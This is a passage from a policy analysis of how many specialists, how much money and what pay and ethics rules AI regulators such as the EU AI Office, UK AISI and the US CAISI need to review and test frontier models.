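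The most widely reported number, 38 new staff, is probably the most misleading. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. But the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice open until September, expected about 40 posts during 2027, subject to the budget. If the two numbers refer to the same posts, as seems likely, few or none of the 38 had started work when enforcement began.

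The notice is open to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists. The specialists' tasks include building benchmarks, running model evaluations and investigating suspected breaches. The skills it lists range from the security of model weights to forecasting.

If the Commission fills every post, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 staff, about four times the size of the current safety unit, to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November it signed an open letter with other groups, some members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test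 results.

More staff wouldn't solve all of the AI Office's problems, some of which come from limits in the EU AI Act itself. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation which found that it was unclear whether the act covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

#### The British and American institutes

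UK AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Money probably explains some of that difference, but in June the Trump administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so its work is now harder to see.

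CAISI's $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that it had to spread over two years. This would pay for about 43 technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, leaving nothing for computing. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million IFP thinks CAISI needs for basic evaluations and baseline standards. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million, because a House rule caps what such a bill can add. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million.

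IFP's fuller estimate is $84 million a year, including about $25 million for building tests and standards and $14 million for running tests and monitoring the field. The rest covers outreach, research, support staff, contractors and computing. IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work. But METR has seen models outgrow tasks within months, so IFP's figure for building tests may be too low. However, the total also includes work that a safety regulator could do without, such as promoting American standards abroad.

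IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

#### The states

Under California's frontier AI law, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. New York is setting up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In Illinois, the reports go to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

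*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. Early on, the state will decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a safety framework must be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has begun to recruit people who know the subject. It may need only a handful of them to sort incident reports well.

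All three states will receive similar documents from the same few developers, so hiring a separate biologist and machine-learning engineer for each state would be wasteful. A shared team could read each framework once and advise all three, and each state would still decide for itself whether to sue.

### A staffing example

How many specialists would a regulator need? Suppose it oversees the ten developers from the earlier estimate of demand for testers, five the size of the giant and five the size of Halden. All of these figures are assumptions:

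- Each developer releases three major models a year and has one yearly audit or assessment, which makes four reviews.
- Reading a report properly takes eight staff-weeks, or four specialists working for two weeks.
- Repeating a model's most important tests takes another 16 staff-weeks.
- Testing a model fully for four risks takes 48 staff-weeks, with three people on each risk for 20 business days.
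- Each specialist has 40 weeks a year for reviews after leave, training and meetings.

| What officials do | Calculation | Staff-weeks a year | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every report | 10 × 4 × 8 | 320 | 8 |
| Read every report and repeat each model's key tests | 320 + (10 × 3 × 16) | 800 | 20 |
| Read every report and test each model fully | 320 + (10 × 3 × 48) | 1,760 | 44 |

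The AI Office's safety unit, with about 40 people, could comfortably read every report. It could also repeat the key tests if its staff spent about half their time on reviews, which would leave the other half for building tests, writing guidance and responding to incidents. It couldn't test every model fully, even if everyone were a technical specialist and did nothing else. CAISI would be in a worse position because its whole budget would barely cover the salaries of 44 specialists. UK AISI probably has enough people for full testing, but it can't make a developer cooperate.

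The number of staff-weeks is the least certain assumption, because regulators have little experience of this work. If every task took twice as long, the three totals would be 16, 40 and 88. More frequent releases would also raise the totals. AI tools could cut the time, at least for reading transcripts and rerunning known tests.

#### Busy months

A regulator staffed for the average workload could also miss deadlines when releases bunch together. Full testing of a model takes 12 people four weeks. If five developers released models in the same month, the regulator would need 60 testers at once, even though 44 specialists would be enough for the year as a whole. Such bunching is quite likely because developers compete with each other.

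This matters most for a release gate that lapses when the tester misses a deadline, like the one in OpenAI's blueprint. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a gate constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test their models. With 36 testers, CAISI could examine three of those five models on time. The other two would reach the public without a finished government test, and no developer would have broken the law. A company that expected a bad result could deliberately choose a busy month for its release.

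A short extension would help if the next month were quiet, but otherwise the queue would grow. The regulator would do better to keep some spare capacity, or to test the models most likely to be dangerous first and give minor ones a lighter check.

### Would private verifiers make a large agency unnecessary?

Supporters of IVOs can fairly say that private firms would do most of the work. In the example, a regulator that relied on these firms could manage with 8 to 20 specialists for reviews instead of 44. Private firms might also supply the 150 people needed to work year-round inside the largest developers, a staff that no government is likely to hire soon.

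But eight specialists who only read reports would depend heavily on the verifiers' honesty. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more truthfully when someone repeats their measurements. A regulator that wants this protection needs staff who can run a test themselves, or who at least know enough to choose someone else to run it and check the work. About 20 reviewers, plus a few people to write standards and handle licences, seems a reasonable minimum for ten developers.

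Khan questions whether a new private assessment industry is worth building, because with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently. That is plausible for tests before release, which a few dozen good people could handle, but less convincing for adequacy assessments, which would take many more. Government testing also revives the worry about political control, which is harder to dismiss after the White House's treatment of CAISI this year.

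### Do specialist agencies extend their remit?

Critics of regulation expect any new agency to look for more to regulate. An office with 100 AI specialists might start with bioweapons and later expand into hiring software, chatbots for children and political bias. Its staff would have the skills to do this work, and each new duty would give the office a reason to request a bigger budget.

Politicians have changed the remits of the existing bodies. European legislators gave the AI Office extra duties through the Digital Omnibus. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick redirected what had been the AI Safety Institute towards national security and foreign AI in June 2025. A narrow founding law therefore offers limited protection, because the next legislature can widen the regulator's remit, but it would still stop officials from doing so on their own.

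Congress could define the risks in the statute and require public consultation before the agency changed a binding rule. Khan notes that American administrative law already requires such consultation, though OpenAI's blueprint omits it. Khan also thinks a remit limited to catastrophic risks would be easier to administer in principle, but cautions that there is no accepted way yet to measure two of the risks OpenAI lists, loss of control and self-improving AI.

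People who want strong oversight of frontier models have their own reason to worry about widening the regulator's remit. If its forty specialists must also enforce rules on deepfake labels, they can no longer work only on frontier models. Legislators who give the regulator more duties should increase its staff at the same time.

### Should capacity come before powers?

A regulator without the staff to judge a model may approve everything, which gives a false impression of safety, or block a harmless model out of caution. Khan worries most that Congress might override state laws before the federal regulator has the methods and people to replace them.

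The European AI Office had about two years to hire staff between the adoption of the AI Act and the start of its enforcement powers. The office grew a good deal, but it began enforcing with far fewer specialists than its critics wanted. In the autumn Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be. But requiring adequate staff before the powers took effect might have delayed them for years, and a government that disliked the powers could have blocked them indefinitely by refusing to fund the staff.

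Some powers also help a regulator build capacity. Specialists learn to judge frontier models by examining them, and they can't do that if developers decide what they see. The Commission already had the legal power to demand answers about the summer's break-ins, and it improved its questions as the Scientific Panel got to work.

Whether Congress should grant a power before the agency is fully staffed therefore depends on the power. Officials can use a right to receive full reports and ask questions from the first day, even with only eight specialists. Congress should also grant the power to suspend a model in an emergency early, because a catastrophe could happen before the agency finishes hiring, but the law should require a written technical assessment with every suspension order. A general requirement for approval before release needs the most staff and does the most damage when there are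 too few. Congress could pass that requirement now and let it take effect once the agency had shown that it could finish its tests on time, for instance by completing ten voluntary evaluations in a row within 20 business days each, at least three of them in the same month.

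## How a regulator can recruit, pay and keep specialists

A regulator can finish its tests on time only if it can hire people who know how to run them, and most of those people could earn far more elsewhere. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily have pay packages worth over $1 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Public bodies offer a fraction of that:

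| Employer | Yearly pay for technical specialists |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AISI | About $88,000–196,000 (£65,000–145,000) |
| US agency, normal pay scale | Up to just under $200,000 |
| US agency, special rate for scarce experts | Up to roughly $290,000 |
| METR | $286,000–503,000 |
| Leading developer | Often over $1 million |

These figures aren't perfectly comparable, because developers pay much of their compensation in shares, while governments tend to offer better pensions. But the highest special rate in the United States is about the same as the bottom of METR's advertised range, so even a nonprofit can outbid a federal agency.

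Some excellent people will work for less than developers pay. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. A regulator can offer less than developers do, as long as the gap is small enough that people who care about the work will accept it.

### Delays, citizenship and shares

The US government takes about 100 days on average to fill a post, and a security clearance can add months. Hiring at the AI Office also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait.

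Citizenship rules further limit whom a regulator can hire. Most US federal posts are open only to American citizens, which excludes many researchers at American developers. The European Commission employs only EU citizens, but UK AISI advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

Shares may be the most expensive obstacle for someone who already works at a developer. American law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects a company in which they own more than a very small stake, so an engineer who moved from Halden to its regulator would have to sell her Halden shares or stay out of any work that affected the company. She could postpone the tax on the sale by reinvesting in approved assets, but if she sold $2 million of shares and their value then doubled, she would miss a $2 million gain, or nearly seven years' pay at the special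 rate. Legislators still shouldn't waive the rule, because an official with $2 million in Halden shares could lose money by reporting that Halden's safeguards don't work.

### Why UK AISI hired faster than the AI Office

In September 2025 the AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Transformer blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought the balance was an unspoken political wish rather than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed out that there are few European AI experts and many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

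The office did attract some good people. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But at least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, told Transformer that its founders deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It pays technical staff an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary, and at the top level it has advertised an allowance larger than the salary. The AI Office has much less freedom, because EU institutions share rigid pay scales that the Commission can't change on its own.

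Copying UK AISI's pay might not be enough, however. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so its researchers can spend their time testing models, while specialists at the AI Office also have to help prepare legal decisions. Some researchers would dislike that work at any salary. But the AI Office, unlike UK AISI, can offer them the power to make a company fix the problems they find.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

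In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon, but the department didn't give that as its reason.

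Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody gave a reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always supposed to be temporary, but the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, simply called Fall the next director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

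Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

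Pay was not among the stated reasons for these changes, and a higher salary wouldn't have kept Burns's job open. People who take a large pay cut to work in government usually want some influence in return. They would have good reason to hesitate before joining an agency that has no permanent director and no longer publishes its research. CAISI's troubles suggest that a regulator needs stable leadership and a right to publish as well as more money.

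### Paying more than the civil service scale

American financial regulators offer the best precedent for special pay. In 1989 Congress exempted the main banking regulators from the normal federal pay scale. It left out the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose lawyers and accountants then earned at least a quarter less than their counterparts at the banking agencies. About 1,000 people, a third of the SEC's staff, left between 1998 and 2000.

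Congress gave the SEC the same freedom to set pay in 2002, and fewer people left in the following years. But the stock market had crashed and Wall Street was hiring less, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from pay. The SEC's pay never came close to matching the banks'. The SEC mainly stopped losing people to other regulators, which suggests that a modest pay rise can help when staff already like the work.

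Higher pay doesn't guarantee good supervision, however. The SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud until 2008, six years after the pay reform, despite repeated, detailed warnings. It failed partly because it sent inexperienced examiners who didn't understand Madoff's supposed trading strategy. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by using special pay to attract lawyers and managers while leaving the biology tests to beginners.

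Special pay can also cause resentment. If a 28-year-old engineer earns $290,000 and their manager earns $190,000, the manager may reasonably feel underpaid. A separate office with its own pay scale would reduce this problem, though it would cost more.

### Other ways to get specialists

Direct hiring lets an agency skip much of the usual ranking of applicants and offer a job to any qualified person. The US government has allowed it for some AI posts since late 2023. It could save weeks, but it doesn't raise the salary or speed up a security clearance. Managers can also hire their friends more easily this way, so a second technical expert should approve each appointment.

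Fixed terms suit people who would serve for two or three years but don't want a government career. They also bring in recent knowledge, which matters because tests go out of date quickly. The drawback is turnover. If all 20 reviewers in the earlier staffing example had two-year terms, the regulator would replace ten every year, and each newcomer might need months to learn how the developers work. A permanent core of perhaps eight people, with the rest on longer fixed terms, would preserve more of that knowledge.

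A developer could also lend staff to the regulator. Suppose Halden lent a biosecurity researcher for a year and kept paying her. She couldn't assess Halden impartially, and Halden's rivals wouldn't want her reading their secrets and then returning to Halden. She could still help to build tests, but she might favour questions that Halden's filter handles well. Loans from universities and foreign testing institutes are safer. A bill from the House science committee would let CAISI exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, so it could borrow an evaluator from UK AISI.

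Staff from nonprofits may have conflicts of interest too. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, an adviser to President Biden, used a little-known law to bring in outside staff. He and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Those policies may have been good, and people often agree with a company without being influenced by it, but an agency that borrows staff should publish who pays them and who funds their employer.

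For emergencies, a regulator could keep a reserve of outside experts who had already passed security checks and signed confidentiality agreements. American law lets agencies employ people for up to 130 days a year under lighter ethics rules, which would suit a university virologist. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has a similar provision on a small scale. Its licensing rules would have to include procedures for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, but these panels would advise only on granting and revoking IVO licences. Congress could also let the Secretary of Commerce consult them before issuing an emergency order.

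A reserve has the same weakness as sharing experts with CISA, because a large cyberattack would keep the best experts busy elsewhere. The regulator would need several reservists for each subject, a yearly exercise to check that they respond when called, and enough permanent staff to tell them what to examine.

Contracts with national laboratories solve part of the pay problem, because contractors run most of these laboratories and don't have to follow civil service pay scales. But the weapons laboratories' physicists and chemists may not know how to get the best performance out of a language model. Some laboratories also do research with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the regulator would have to check for conflicts of interest before hiring them. And if a laboratory does all the tests for years, the regulator may no longer have anyone who could spot a bad test.

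### Money and pay in three federal texts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given CAISI a legal basis and made it responsible for licensing IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gives much of that work to the Under Secretary instead. The science committee's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep CAISI as a voluntary tester with no power to regulate. The three texts treat staff and money very differently:

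| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | None | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 |
| Fees | From IVOs and large developers, up to the centre's costs | From large developers, for registration only | None |
| Special pay | Yes, with no limit on numbers | None | Yes, for at most 15 people |
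| End date for the body | Three years after enactment | None | Five years after enactment |

The draft's pay clause would have let the Secretary of Commerce hire scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the normal hiring and pay rules, and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, already has a similar power but can use it for only 15 people, a limit the draft would have removed.

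An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the $100 million each year. The fees would have been more dependable because they would have gone into a separate account that CAISI could spend without another vote. If five developers the size of the giant in the earlier cost example split the full $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or 0.04% of its revenue.

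Two other features of the draft would have made recruitment harder. It gave CAISI 27 duties, including listing occupations that need AI training and developing tools to detect synthetic content, so specialists hired to test frontier models could easily have been assigned other work. It would also have closed the centre after three years unless Congress renewed it, so someone who joined six months after the law passed would have entered an office due to close in two and a half years.

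The FRONTIER Act drops the end date, but also the money and the special pay. It creates the post of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, which says only that the Secretary of Commerce will appoint this person. The department's other under secretaries need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Skipping that process would fill the post sooner, but the Under Secretary might have less standing in a dispute with the White House.

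Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations and set up two confidential reporting systems. If it took the usual 100 days to hire the first specialists, they would have 80 days to help write rules for a new profession. The Secretary could staff the new office sooner by transferring CAISI's remaining staff, since CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't mention CAISI.

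The registration fee wouldn't pay for reading incident reports or checking an IVO's work. This restriction is odd because keeping a list of developers is probably the office's cheapest task. Congress could fix much of this by copying the draft's pay and fee clauses into the FRONTIER Act and leaving out the three-year limit.

The science committee's bill is more modest. Its $20 million would easily cover the salaries of fifteen experts at the top special rate, which would total about $4.4 million a year. That could be enough for a good small testing team but not for a regulator. One of the bill's best clauses, also in the Great American AI Act draft, costs nothing. It would entitle CAISI's director to take part in any White House process for coordinating AI policy among agencies, and to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. After this year's events, that access might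 attract some specialists more than a pay rise would.

### What drug-company fees did for reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on industry fees for more than thirty years. Before 1992 it had too few reviewers, and companies could wait years for a decision on a new drug. Congress then let the FDA charge drug companies and spend the money on reviewing their applications. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

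With the fees, the FDA increased its review staff by about 77% in the first eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office. The new staff were only part of the reason, because the FDA had also agreed to meet deadlines.

People still argue about whether this made reviews less careful. The General Accounting Office found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to prove much. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and the link weakened after corrections but didn't disappear.

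Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies, including how quickly reviewers must work. Critics say this makes the FDA treat companies as customers, although the fees don't buy approval for any particular drug. For the first ten years, the law also stopped the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so drug review, which companies wanted most, grew fastest.

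An AI regulator could avoid most of these problems by charging each developer a yearly fee based on revenue instead of a fee for each model. Its income then wouldn't depend on how many releases it approved. Congress should set the deadlines itself after hearing from the public as well as from developers, and let the regulator spend the fees on any of its work on frontier models, including work on incidents after release. Some ordinary tax money would still be useful, so that five developers don't supply the whole budget.

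### Moving between regulator and developer

Staff who move between regulators and developers bring useful knowledge. Someone who has worked on Halden's safeguards knows which records to ask for and which explanations to doubt. UK AISI and the AI Office would have missed some of their best people if they had refused to hire from developers. But officials who hope to work for a developer later may be lenient with it.

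The evidence is mixed on whether regulatory staff go easy on firms that might later hire them. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in their earlier cases. But a 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The results may differ because a defence firm wants someone who knows how to bring a strong case, while a patent applicant just wants the patent.

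AI testers could fall into either group. A tester who broke through Halden's biology filter in an afternoon would show the skill that Halden's safety team needs. But an official who decides whether Halden's precautions are adequate is more like the patent examiner, because Halden benefits directly from a favourable decision. The rules should therefore be stricter for people who make decisions than for people who run tests.

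#### Christiano and the OpenAI board

Paul Christiano has moved from OpenAI to government and back. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he worked on evaluating frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee in September 2026.

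Accounts of his government job differ. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a current CAISI adviser who will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Financial News (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised the Commerce Department, and that the appointment had added to suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 15% over the next three years, and joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acts well. His explanation doesn't sound like that of someone doing the company a favour, and the safety committee may well be better with him on it.

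But the arrangement bars the adviser from all model evaluations, the work for which CAISI most needs him. Recusing himself only from OpenAI matters wouldn't have been enough, since he could also have affected how CAISI treated OpenAI's competitors. A regulator with a hundred specialists could manage without him, but one with twenty would lose a large part of its senior expertise.

Departing officials may also have knowledge that developers want. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. A policy adviser mostly brings political knowledge and contacts, but a tester who leaves for Halden may remember the regulator's secret test questions. The regulator would then have to replace those questions or trust her not to use them.

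#### What a cooling-off period costs

American law already bars former officials from ever representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Under these rules, former officials can still take a job at a developer. A stricter rule applies to senior bank examiners, who can't accept a paid job at a bank they have overseen until a year after they leave the agency.

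A similar ban for AI specialists would remove some temptation but make recruitment harder. Someone who could earn $1 million a year at a developer gives up $1.42 million by working for the regulator for two years at $290,000 a year. If she then has to spend a year at a nonprofit on $400,000 before any developer can hire her, she gives up another $600,000, which raises the total by 42%.

A narrower ban could cover only the developers she had assessed. If those were Halden and one other, she could still work for any of the rest. For this to work, the regulator would have to assign each specialist to a few developers, and it would lose some of the benefit of having people who can compare the whole industry.

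The regulator could also pay departing specialists while they wait to join a developer they had assessed. Six months at the special rate costs $145,000 per person. If five of its 20 specialists left for such developers every year, this would cost $725,000 a year, which is little compared with any of the budgets proposed for CAISI. Six months is long enough for some of what they know about the unreleased models of their new employer's rivals to go out of date.
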